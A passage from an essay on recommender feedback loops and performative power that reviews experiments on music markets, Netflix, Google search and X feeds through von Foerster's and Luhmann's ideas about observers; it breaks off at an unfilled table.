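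Both groups are as rigidly coupled as a group can be, so rigidity alone does not determine how much power their members have. Muniesa illustrates the conjecture by comparing a craft workshop with an assembly line. Workers on the line see little meaning in their own steps, while an outsider can follow the whole process. But the engineer who laid out the line has plenty of influence over it. A platform's recommender also has designers, so it is a poor model for a crowd that nobody controls.

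### Two identical platforms

The most direct application of the conjecture to recommenders is an article by Chavalarias, published in English as *The unlikely encounter between von Foerster and Snowden* (2016). The French version begins with a thought experiment. Two social networks, A and B, open on the same day with identical features and one user each. Every so often, one user invites a newcomer, who always joins that user's network. Every user on either network is equally likely to send the next invitation. Chavalarias calls this the most trivial recommendation system possible. Mathematicians call it a Pólya urn, after a version in which someone draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same color.

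If the first invitation comes from A, A has two of the three users and a 2/3 chance of sending the next invitation. The chance that the first two newcomers both join A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both join B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one joining each. After n newcomers, every possible split between the networks is still equally likely. In the run that Chavalarias simulated, A's share wandered at first and then settled near 80 percent. Another run would settle somewhere else, and every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

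An analyst who saw A holding steady at 80 percent might wrongly conclude that it was the better product, and a list of who joined which network would not reveal the mistake. Suppose there were no invitations, and each newcomer independently joined A with a fixed probability that reflected A's quality. If the analyst initially considers every value of that probability equally likely, the chance that the first two newcomers both join A is 1/3, the same as with invitations. The probabilities also match for every longer sequence, so the two explanations fit any single history equally well. Only rerunning the process from the start could distinguish them, because A would return to 80 percent if quality determined its share, but would probably settle at a different share if invitations did.

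The urn also fits the conjecture less well than Chavalarias suggests, because copying makes the outcome harder to predict until the run is well under way. Before the networks open, an outsider who knows the rule can't say anything about A's final share. If a thousand newcomers instead chose by tossing fair coins, the outsider could be almost certain that A would end up with between 45 and 55 percent.

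Copying also doesn't take influence away from individuals. Suppose one newcomer ignores her invitation and picks a network herself. If N people are already on the networks, her choice moves A's expected final share by 1/(N + 1), because some later newcomers will follow her, others will follow them, and so on. For the first newcomer, that is a third of the market. For the thousandth, it is about 0.1 percentage points. If a million people all chose independently, each would move the final share by only 0.0001 percentage points. The thousandth newcomer therefore has about a thousand times as much effect as she would if nobody copied anyone, though she may feel that the contest is already over.

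### The same songs in eight worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran the same music market several times from the same starting point. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

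In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds that showed download counts saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose without seeing the counts.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) lists the results side by side. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all songs are equally popular, toward 1, when one song gets all the downloads. The last two columns give the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, or between two groups of people who didn't see the download counts.

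| Experiment | Gini, counts shown | Gini, no counts | Difference, counts shown | Difference, no counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Column sorted by downloads | 0.51 | 0.20 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |

The average song had a share of only 2.1 percent, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points is large. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who saw no counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar audiences, the researchers argue that no amount of knowledge about the songs or the audiences could have removed the uncertainty.

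Chavalarias sees this unpredictability as the insiders' experience that von Foerster described, but the participants couldn't have experienced it, because each saw only one of the eight worlds. Only someone outside could compare them all. Salganik and colleagues note that from within one world, success would have seemed predictable in retrospect.

### Picking the winner early

Chavalarias takes his evidence about the outsider from *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market* (Ormerod and Glass, 2009). Ormerod and Glass searched the music market's records for a rule that would identify the eventual winner soon after the start. After every download, they divided the mean number of downloads per song by the median. This ratio stays near 1 while the songs do about equally well and rises when a few pull ahead. Once it had been above 1.10 for two downloads in a row, they checked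 whether the song then in the lead went on to win.

| Type of world | Worlds | Sole leader won | One of several joint leaders won | Rule missed the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sorted by downloads | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Counts shown in a random grid | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| No counts | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the sorted worlds, the rule produced a prediction after 40 to 61 of roughly 900 to 1,150 downloads. Ormerod and Glass write that it always found the winner in these worlds, alone or in a small group. Their table shows an exception, a world whose winner was in an eleven-way tie for third place when the rule was applied. Their text also puts one of the three successful joint leaders in third place. They then tried the rule on two datasets they hadn't used to design it, and it picked the winner in one and the runner-up in the other.

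That is a good record with 48 songs to choose from, but it doesn't show that social influence makes a market more predictable overall. The winners in the sorted worlds were easier to spot because they won by more, taking between 13 and 19 percent of all downloads, while the winners in the two worlds without counts took less than 5 percent. The rule also triggered sooner in those two worlds, after 38 and 31 downloads, so it used less data.

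A forecaster who wanted to predict the shares of all 48 songs would prefer a market without counts. By watching one group of listeners, she could forecast another group's shares to within about 0.4 percentage points per song, before anyone in the second group had heard any of the songs.

The outsider's rule in this reanalysis needs only the current download counts. In the sorted worlds, every participant saw all of these counts, with the leading song at the top of the page, and could have calculated the same forecast. The contrast in the data is therefore between forecasts made before the market opened and forecasts made a little later. Chavalarias treats it as a contrast between the views from inside and outside, and counts the two studies together as the first experimental confirmation of the theorem.

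Researchers in neither study asked participants whether they felt able to influence the result. The experiment recorded what participants played, how they rated it and what they downloaded. Researchers could test the half of the claim about insiders in a new, similar market by asking participants how much they thought one download mattered. In some worlds, they could also add a single false download at a random moment and measure how much it changed the final shares. The urn model suggests that early participants would have more influence than they think.

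### What the download counts changed

Krumme and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the participants were trivial machines. They modeled each choice in two steps. A listener first picks a song to play, with a probability that depends on its title, its place on the page and its download count. She then decides whether to download it based only on its quality. This is an urn with an extra step, because a song gains an advantage with later listeners only if somebody likes it enough to download it. With one adjustable number for the strength of the influence, the model came close to the measured results. For the sorted column, it gave a Gini coefficient of 0.52, against 0.51 in the experiment.

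If the model is right, the crowd influenced which songs people tried but not what they thought of them. The evidence that it left their opinions unchanged is indirect. Krumme and colleagues show that, among people who saw no counts, a title's appeal was unrelated to the song's quality, and that the data fit a model in which the crowd doesn't affect whether people download a song they have played. A direct test would compare how often people downloaded a given song after playing it, with and without a high count beside it.

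They also ran the model for 100,000 plays, about 40 times as many as in the real experiment. The difference between groups without counts almost vanished, while two worlds with visible counts still differed by 0.8 points per song, so accident still determined part of their ranking. But good songs came up more often, and listeners found more music they liked, with downloads rising from 39 to 51 per hundred plays.

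Even when the order was random, people were more likely to play songs near the top of the column. The sorted worlds therefore combined two influences, the counts and a ranking based on them. That ranking is the simplest kind of recommender, one that gives everyone the same list.

Whoever controls such a list has a power that its readers lack. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment in which 12,207 participants used a music market whose true popularity ranking the researchers had inverted. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this was not true of the market as a whole. The result supports Chavalarias's worry about manipulation better than either of the studies he used, because the researchers changed the outcome as well as predicting it.

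### Recommenders that spread an audience out

Modern recommenders show different lists to different people, so they don't necessarily push everyone toward the same hits. Chavalarias cites studies that found effects in both directions, and models based on Pólya urns that could produce either, depending on the recommender's settings. He also cites a management article that advises companies selling single items to choose a recommender that reduces variety, while companies with monthly subscribers can choose one that offers pleasant surprises.

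Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of viewing choices to the records of two million Netflix users in the United States, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. They then calculated how viewing would change if Netflix replaced its recommender with one of three simpler ones. They measured concentration by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each title's share of plays, which equals the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same title.

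| Replacement recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. The list of popular titles, which is most like the sorted column in the music market, would concentrate viewing the most. Matrix factorization, which Netflix relied on about ten years ago, predicts a user's tastes from patterns shared across many users' histories. It would concentrate viewing almost as much, even though it gives each user a personal list. The current recommender spreads viewing nearly as widely as random choice does, so the effect depends on how well a recommender can distinguish between users.

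To check the model, Zielnicki and colleagues ran an experiment that showed some kinds of titles more often and others less. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did. But the comparison of recommenders is still a calculation that replaces one set of lists with another and leaves out the rounds of retraining that would follow.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day field experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received every improvement the engineers released. Concentration fell by 5.7 percent in the recommendations and by 1.2 percent in what people played. The most popular 5 percent of titles lost share, mainly to moderately popular ones, and the share of the less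 popular half of the catalog hardly changed.

Aridor and colleagues attribute this to popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favor popular items. Suppose a viewer would most enjoy a moderately popular documentary. A recommender with too little evidence about her taste shows her a current hit, which she may ignore. A better one infers her taste more accurately from the same records and shows her the documentary. Hits lose some of the recommendations they received by default, but the most obscure titles gain little because too few people have watched them for the system to learn who would like them.

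The improvements also made people rely more on the recommendations. The share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5 percent, and total viewing time rose by 0.37 percent. The changes are small, but they came from only two months of routine engineering. As people relied more on the system, the audience became less uniform, whereas Chavalarias expected recommenders to make people's relations more rigid and their preferences more alike.

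Other research suggests the opposite. In their review of earlier work, Aridor and colleagues cite Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) and Calvano and colleagues (2025), who found that popularity bias in classic algorithms can concentrate consumption on the most popular products. They also cite an experiment on Spotify by Holtz and colleagues (2020), in which personalization spread listening out. They argue that the effect changes as algorithms improve, which would reconcile many of these results. All six worked at Netflix, which has a commercial interest in the finding that better recommenders are good for variety. The random assignment and the size of the experiment still make the direction of its result credible.

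The people in a less concentrated audience can still be more predictable. Suppose half of the video site's viewers watch only repair and the other half only cooking. Two plays picked at random will match half the time. They would also match half the time if every viewer tossed a coin to choose between repair and cooking before each clip. The index is the same, but the site can predict every viewer perfectly in the first case and can only guess in the second. Netflix may have spread its subscribers over more titles while making each subscriber easier to forecast, and no one could tell from the published measures of concentration.

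The two groups in the Netflix experiment also used the same Netflix, so if a series became a hit because friends talked about it, people in both groups would hear about it. A loop running through the whole public would shift both groups together, and comparing them would not reveal it. Salganik and colleagues could detect such a loop because listeners in each world never saw what those in the other seven had downloaded.

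## How a system can measure its own influence

Repeatedly pressing the square-root key on a calculator leads to 1 from any positive number. Starting from 16, the results are 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19 and so on. Repeated fourth, tenth or hundredth roots also end at 1. An observer can see that a system has settled and predict what it will do next, but in *For Niklas Luhmann*, von Foerster concluded that it is impossible in principle to find out which operation produces the stability. If he was right, a platform with a settled model could never learn how much of its users' behavior it causes.

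### Moving a settled forecast

When the clip queue's forecast, θ, has settled at 2, the records look the same whether viewers watch 1 + θ/2 clips or want two clips and ignore the queue. Another year of records at that forecast would not distinguish the two cases.

The engineers can tell the two cases apart by changing the forecast. If they queue three clips, the average rises to 2.5 in the first case and stays at 2 in the second. Suppose they choose 100 of 200 viewers at random for the longer queue, and viewers typically differ from the average by about one clip. Chance alone produces a difference of about 0.14 clips between the groups, so a difference of 0.5 stands out. If the engineers lengthened the queue by only a tenth of a clip on average, the effect would be a tenth as large, and they would need 100 times as many viewers to detect it as reliably.

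An observer can tell von Foerster's operations apart just as easily away from their resting point. The square root of 16 is 4, and its fourth root is 2. Near 1, each square root removes about half the remaining distance to 1, and each fourth root removes about three quarters. His claim therefore holds for an observer who only watches a settled system, but not for one who can disturb it and see how it responds.

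Part of the claim is still true even then, because infinitely many operations turn 16 into 4. Each trial shows the response to only one disturbance. Raising the queue from two clips to three doesn't show what ten clips would do, so the engineers would have to try ten or assume that the response keeps changing at the same rate.

### What old records can show

Many companies would rather not experiment on their users, and they already have years of records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when such records are enough. Each record contains a person's features x (such as age or past viewing), the model's prediction ŷ, and the outcome y. The prediction may influence the outcome but not the features. The company wants to know

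M(x, ŷ) = the average outcome for people with features x if the company sets their prediction to ŷ

With M, the system could calculate how people would react to a new model before releasing it. Von Foerster told his audience of sociologists that he had only ever been able to consider "what would be—if", and the system can use M to answer that kind of question.

This is difficult because most models are deterministic, so people with the same features always get the same prediction. Suppose the site forecasts three clips for retired viewers and one for students. If the retired viewers watch more, the reason could be their free time or their longer queue, and the site has no retired viewers with a one-clip queue for comparison. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that without further assumptions, no amount of data from a deterministic model identifies M. This confirms von Foerster's claim for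 a company that only watches its users and knows nothing else about them. But they found three situations in which old records identify M.

A system can measure its own influence when its predictions contain some randomness. The old model must sometimes have given each kind of person the predictions that the new model would give them. If the site had queued one, two or three clips at random for 10,000 viewers, it could use its records to estimate the effect of each extra clip (0.5) to within about 0.02. Noise that a company adds to its predictions to protect privacy can serve the same purpose. Banks have a harder time because regulations prevent them from assigning interest rates at random to see who repays.

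A system can also measure its influence from records alone when the model's formula is more complicated than the direct link between features and outcomes. Let x be the number of clips a viewer watched on a typical night last month, and suppose that without a forecast, the viewer would watch ax clips tonight. The site forecasts x²/4 clips, and each clip forecast adds b clips to viewing. The site finds that viewers with x = 2 watch 1.5 clips, while those with x = 4 watch 4. If forecasts had no effect, doubling x would only double the viewing, to 3. Solving 2a + b = 1.5 and 4a + 4b = 4 gives b = 1/2, so each clip forecast adds half a clip. This result depends on the assumption that viewing without a forecast is proportional to x, because the site would see the same numbers if viewers ignored the forecast and watched x/2 + x²/8 clips.

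The third situation is a sharp cutoff. Suppose the site queues three clips for viewers with a score above 2.5 and two for everyone else. Viewers with scores of 2.49 and 2.51 are nearly identical, so a jump in viewing at the cutoff must come from the queue. To apply the result to viewers far from the cutoff, the engineers have to assume that the longer queue adds the same amount of viewing for everyone.

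Accidental variation in a live system can help in much the same way. *Market or Markets* (2024) describes a 2016 study by Edelman and Lai, who noticed that small differences in what people typed determined whether Google showed its own flight-search box. They found that the box raised paid clicks to travel agencies by 65 percent and cut unpaid clicks by 55 percent.

All three methods require the company to have recorded its predictions along with the features and outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the methods on census data with simulated reactions added. They trained a second model that took the first model's predictions as one of its inputs. When one of the three conditions held, the second model could predict outcomes after the first model was replaced. When none held, including the predictions increased its errors. They recommend relying on such methods only for small updates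 to the first model, because the results depend more heavily on the assumptions when updates are larger.

### A number for a firm's power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, used the same "what if" comparison to measure how far a firm can change people's behavior by changing its algorithm. Let U be a group of people, and let z(u) be the data on person u as things stand. If the firm took some other action f, the data on that person would be z_f(u). F is the set of actions open to the firm, and dist measures how far apart two pieces of data are. The firm's performative power is

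P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over everyone in U, and E averages over the randomness in each person's reaction. Together they give the average change per person. The supremum, "sup", picks out the action that changes people most.

Suppose the video site now queues two clips and could queue anything from zero to three. Switching the queue off would lower average viewing by one clip, more than any other option would change it, so the site's power is at least 1. It may be higher, because the formula adds up the sizes of individual changes, while an experiment that compares groups measures only changes in the average. If a new ranking led 100 viewers to watch one more clip and another 100 to watch one fewer, average viewing would stay the same, even though each person's viewing changed by one clip. An experiment on any single action therefore gives a lower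 bound on the site's power.

With a lower bound, a regulator can show that a firm has at least a certain amount of power without knowing its prices or internal workings. Antitrust cases normally begin by defining a market, which is difficult for a platform that is free to viewers and funded by advertisers. A firm's power still depends on competition. In a simple model where people can alter their own data by spending effort or money, Hardt and colleagues showed that a monopoly can have considerable power, while two firms with interchangeable services may have none because people can leave.

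A lower bound is less useful to an engineer who wants to know whether retraining will settle, because the convergence theorem needs an upper limit on ε, the sensitivity of the data. An experiment shows only that ε is at least as large as the reaction it measured, and some untried model might provoke a larger one. The experiment can therefore prove that a loop is too strong for the theorem's guarantee, but not that it is weak enough. In December 2025, Fybish and Susnjak wrote that practitioners still lacked a straightforward way to assess how strongly their models affect people. They proposed a matrix that sorts applications by the strength of the effect and the seriousness of its consequences.

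### Rearranging Google's results

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2.42 billion euros for favoring its own comparison shopping service in search results. The dispute was partly about how many clicks a website loses when Google moves it down the page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this without Google's help in *An engine not a camera*.

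Researchers wrote a browser extension and recruited 85 people, either personally or by email. Whenever a participant searched on Google, the extension chose at random between the original page and six altered versions. These versions swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or combined the two kinds of change. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay to notice. From September 2023 to January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, one for each search. After cleaning, 45,625 clicks remained, 98.9 percent of them from Google. The rest came from Bing, where the extension tested only one swap.

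Google's top result got a click in 43 percent of searches. When the extension moved it to second place, it got a click in 24 percent, a loss of about 44 percent of its clicks. In third place it lost more than half. Shopping boxes made the effect larger on the few pages where they normally appear. On those pages, a result in second place below ads and boxes got 66 percent fewer clicks than the same result in first place with no ads or boxes.

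Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then estimated the possible effect on a competing shopping site. They supposed that 80 percent of its visitors come from Google, and that 70 percent of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. If the site loses an average of 53 percent of those visitors, Google could redirect about 30 percent of the site's total visitors (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

The experiment also provides real data on the video site's first problem, in which repair clips stayed on top because the top position drew clicks. In every order tested, the result in first place got the most clicks on average, so an engine trained on raw clicks would tend to keep whichever of these orders it started with. But relevance mattered too, because Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than other results did there. Moving that result from second place to first multiplied its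 clicks by about 1.8, compared with 4 at the video site. If position has the same effect on every result, one with less than about 56 percent of its rival's appeal could not hold first place, whereas a clip at the video site needed just over a quarter.

The analysis assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect how people behave in later searches, and the researchers kept the changes small to make this plausible. They point out that an earlier experiment on Bing, which figured in the Commission's case, had to end after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. Their figures therefore describe Google's power over the next click. If Google put poor results first for a year, people might learn to look further down the page or switch to another search engine.

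### Feeds and political attitudes

A change in ranking can affect clicks without changing what people think. During the 2020 US election, researchers tested changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds, publishing the results in 2023. According to *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), these experiments found no evidence that a chronological feed, or a change in how much people saw from their own political side, affected polarization or political attitudes.

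Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result for video in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and recommendations. In three of their four studies, participants started with a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from four recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned participants to balanced recommendations, with two videos for each side, or slanted ones, with three of the four on the same side as the last video. In the fourth study, participants watched a fixed sequence that either became more extreme or did not.

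The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 among conservatives. Opinions on the issue hardly moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the first three studies could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04, and most differences were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions, both in the third study, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

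The participants' choices did not retrain the recommender, so the study tested how recommendations affect people but not how people's choices then affect recommendations. The viewing sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, which Liu and colleagues note is far longer than in most persuasion experiments. They still can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, susceptible groups. YouTube may also have had a polarizing effect in the past and then changed its system in response to criticism.

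In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to intercept the X feeds of 1,256 people and send the posts to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, such as animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension spent seven days moving hostile posts far down the feed for one group and adding extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

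People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100 (95 percent interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of rising hostility between American parties. Anger and sadness also shifted while people scrolled, but not in the survey after the experiment. The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in 2025.

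| Experiment | Participants | Exposure | Clear effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 85 | One search at a time, over five months | Top result lost 44% of its clicks in second place | Not tested |
| YouTube-style site | 8,883 | 23 minutes on average | Choice of videos | Opinions on the issue |
| Hostile posts on X | 1,256 | 7 days | About 2 degrees in feelings toward the other party | Reposts and likes |

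The effects on X are small, and the intervals nearly reach zero, but showing people fewer hostile posts and showing them more had opposite effects, which supports both results. The effects were not proportional to the change in exposure, however. The first group saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than its control group, and the second saw 23 percent more, so a proportional response would have made the first effect about four times as large as the second. It was slightly smaller. Chance could explain this, because both estimates are imprecise. The kind of post may also matter, because the added posts agreed with the participant's own politics. If the difference is real, a single sensitivity ε would describe these people badly.

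Piccardi and colleagues think earlier experiments gave mixed results because the changes they made to feeds were too diffuse. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts and adds others, so its effects may cancel out. The studies also measured different things, and a week with an altered feed may change how people feel about their political opponents without changing their views on policies such as the minimum wage. The seven-week experiment that switched X's algorithm on did find a shift in political opinions.

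### When everyone's feed changes at once

All these experiments changed what a few people saw while the rest of the platform stayed the same. The experiment on X involved only 1,256 people, so users who wrote hostile posts lost almost none of their audience and had no reason to write differently. If X pushed such posts down for everyone, those users would lose much of their reach, and the supply of posts could change as well as their order.

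The clip queue can show how large the error might be. Suppose people also watch more when their friends do, so that a viewer with a queue of θ clips watches

1 + 0.3θ + 0.2 × (the average queue of all viewers)

If the whole site has the same queue, this is 1 + θ/2, as before. But if the engineers add one clip for a few viewers, the average queue hardly moves, and they measure an effect of 0.3, whereas adding a clip for everyone would have an effect of 0.5. A longer test would not close this gap, though it does eventually give the right answer when the problem is slow habits.

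The effect through other people can also have the opposite sign from the direct effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation service that recommends a small road around an accident. In a test on ten drivers, the detour would save time. If the service sent everyone that way, the small road could become slower than the main one.

One remedy is to vary the share of people who get the change. Suppose the site adds a clip to the queues of 10 percent of viewers in some cities and 90 percent in others, choosing both the cities and the viewers at random. In every city, viewers with the extra clip in their queue watch 0.3 clips more than viewers without it. Viewers without it also watch 0.16 clips more in the 90 percent cities than in the 10 percent cities, because the average queue there is 0.8 clips longer. Dividing 0.16 by 0.8 gives the missing 0.2. This works only if people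 are influenced mainly by others in their own city, which is doubtful on a platform where a clip can quickly become popular everywhere.

Some effects leave no unaffected group. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, a 2005 paper on search rankings, argues that even the owner of the world's most popular search engine couldn't run a clean experiment on it, because earlier rankings would already have affected which pages people visit and link to, and those effects would carry over into the next test. The paper therefore relies on mathematical analysis and simulation. In von Foerster's terms, the whole web is a non-trivial machine, and these engineers have no second copy to compare it with.

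### Who measures, and what happens to the result

Constructivists, who hold that observers help make what they know, object more broadly that no measurement is independent of an observer, so performative power can't be a property of the platform alone. The definition partly supports this objection, since someone has to choose the people, the actions, the outcome and the measure of distance. From one experiment on Google, an investigator can report a loss of 19 percentage points, a loss of 44 percent or, counting only pages with shopping boxes, a loss of 66 percent. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningful measure requires the investigator's discretion and knowledge of the subject.

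But once investigators have made those choices, they can't choose the result. The European Commission, using different people and data, had reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a move from first to third place. Two observers who ask the same question can compare results and find that one of them is wrong. The objection shows that investigators have to state the question precisely, but it gives no reason to distrust the answer.

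Second-order cybernetics is useful in practice because it directs attention to the people who measure. According to the abstract of the *Science* paper on X, platforms hold "the sole power" to study the effects of ranking. A company can change its whole system and follow people for years, but it also has an interest in the result and can keep it private. Browser extensions give outsiders some of this power, but they can rearrange only what reaches the user's screen. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full supply of posts, so to add hostile posts to some feeds, they had to take them from other participants' feeds.

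The choice of which outcome to measure can determine whether anyone notices an effect. In the experiment on X, reordering posts changed users' feelings toward the other party but had no detectable effect on reposts, likes or time spent on the site. A company that tracked only engagement would have concluded that the reordering made no difference. In the YouTube-style studies, a company that tracked only viewing would have seen a large effect and might have assumed that opinions had changed too. In von Foerster's terms, the observer's purpose belongs in the analysis, and here it determines which of two true findings the company reports.

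Measuring people may also change them. Participants in the experiment on X answered more than a dozen questions in their feeds about the other party, which could have made them think about it more than usual. The control groups saw the same surveys, so any shared effect cancels out of the comparison. In the search experiment, the researchers discarded each person's first four days of clicks, when people are most aware of taking part in a study.

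Publishing the result can also change behavior. If people read that the top search result gets many of its clicks just for being on top, some may start to look further down. Suppose that before publication, a result loses 44 percent of its clicks when it moves down one place, and that publishing a figure of p percent lowers the true loss to 44 − p/4 percent. Researchers who publish 44 will find a loss of 33 the next time they measure. If they keep publishing their latest measurement, the figures run 44, 33, 35.75, 35.06 and approach 35.2, the only figure that remains true after publication. The researchers face the pollster's problem from 1954. Including the observer in the system changes the figure from 44 to 35.2, and the researchers can calculate 35.2 only if they have measured how readers respond to the published 44.

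## People who adapt to being observed

A listener enjoys an old pop song but skips it because she thinks playing it would fill her page with similar songs. The streaming service logs the skip, and its next model is a little less likely to recommend the song to her. She was responding to what she believes the service records about her, not only to the song. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann called this second-order observation, which means observing how another observer observes.

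### Holding back

Suppose that, with no recommender, the listener would play a certain singer six times a week. Each week the service recommends two of the singer's songs for every play it logged the week before. She doesn't want a page full of one singer, so she plays the singer one time fewer for every four recommendations. Six plays bring 12 recommendations, which cut her plays to three. Three plays bring six recommendations, and her plays rise to 4.5. The swings shrink until she plays the singer four times a week and the service recommends eight songs. Retraining would then change nothing, although the log understates her taste for the singer by a third.

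The listener and the service resemble the two observers in the closing figure of "Objects", whose eigenbehaviors produce each other. Von Foerster compared them to snakes, one eating the other's tail as if it were its own, and added, "here is the origin of ethics." His account requires each observer to take the other for an observer like itself. The listener may do this, but the service models only her plays and skips, so the figure fits at most half of the loop between them.

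The numbers don't prove that she is observing anything, either, because they would be the same if she had just got tired of the singer. The service could test which is true by leaving her page as it is and announcing that it will ignore this week's plays. A tired listener would still play the singer four times, but one who had been holding back would go up to six.

### Luhmann's closed systems

Luhmann thought that second-order observation was characteristic of modern society. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, give the example of people who consider how the market values a house when they buy it. Researchers likewise look at both a finding and how their colleagues receive it.

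Luhmann's theory rests on operational closure, which means that a system's operations connect only to other operations of the same system. In a mind, thoughts lead to further thoughts, and in society, one communication leads to another. Outside events can disturb such a system, but its own structure determines how it responds. Two people therefore can't see into each other's minds, and each must act without knowing what the other will do. Luhmann called this double contingency and put it as "I'll do what you want if you do what I want." He argued that communication develops because of this uncertainty, as past exchanges teach each side what to expect.

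Closure describes the streaming service's problem well. The listener knows whether she pressed "like" because she enjoyed a song or because she wanted more songs by the same band, but both reasons leave the same entry in the log. But the theory doesn't help anyone estimate how often listeners act for each reason. Leydesdorff (2009), in *The Biological Metaphor of a Second-Order Observer and the Sociological Discourse*, traces this weakness to Luhmann's definition of observation as drawing a distinction and indicating one side of it, such as "liked" rather than "not liked". He objects that this definition supplies only a category for an observation. He would treat second-order observations as expectations about what observers in different positions might find, which researchers can then test against data.

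### What the machine observes

Luhmann's theory has also led sociologists to ask what an algorithm does when people communicate with it. In *Artificial Communication*, Esposito (2017) argued that self-learning algorithms reproduce the ability to communicate, not human intelligence. These algorithms draw on what web users contribute, knowingly or not, and can produce information that nobody had in mind. For example, a ranking built from millions of plays may not match any listener's opinion.

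Esposito called the resulting situation "virtual double contingency". A user can't predict the algorithm's response, much as she can't predict another person's. In Zönnchen and colleagues' account, the algorithm faces no uncertainty of its own. It processes other people's perspectives and returns them to her, as a mirror shows her own face from outside. In a 2022 book, Esposito writes that if machines contribute to social intelligence, it will be because people have learned to communicate with them.

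Zönnchen and colleagues apply the theory to language models, which they count as cognitive systems because cognition in Luhmann's sense doesn't require a mind. An ordinary program rigidly follows its developers' instructions, while a language model also absorbs patterns from recorded communication, which could have turned out differently. The model distinguishes plausible from implausible continuations of a text, but they doubt that it can perform re-entry, in which a system applies the distinction between itself and its environment to its own operations. The immune system lacks re-entry because it separates the body's cells from invaders without observing itself doing so. Second-order observation requires re-entry, so if they are right, a language model can write about how its user sees it but can't observe the user as an observer.

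The criterion is hard to test. Zönnchen and colleagues say that a model would show a nascent form of reflexivity if it asked whether its output was plausible and changed its processing accordingly. A model that checks a step in its reasoning, finds an error and corrects it seems to come close. But they also argue that when a model writes "Is this step correct?", as models often do while reasoning, the question is only the most plausible next piece of text. If that statistical origin disqualifies the question, no behavior could count as evidence of re-entry. The researchers are highly skeptical that language models will ever develop re-entry, but they don't rule it out.

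An engineer can ask what a model represents. A recommender that treats every "like" as a sign of enjoyment doesn't represent what listeners believe about the recommender. Its designers could add such a representation if they knew how listeners respond to what they think it records.

### Same songs, different beliefs

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this by changing what people believed about an algorithm while keeping the songs random. They distinguish naive users, who respond to each song in whatever way they enjoy most at that moment, from strategic users, who choose their responses to get the most enjoyment over all songs, including those they expect the algorithm to pick as a result. Strategic users' beliefs about the algorithm don't have to be true.

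The researchers recruited 750 people online and analyzed 657, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or had extreme results. Each participant used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told a random subset of participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they also split all participants into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the third nothing about the algorithm.

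| What participants were told | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
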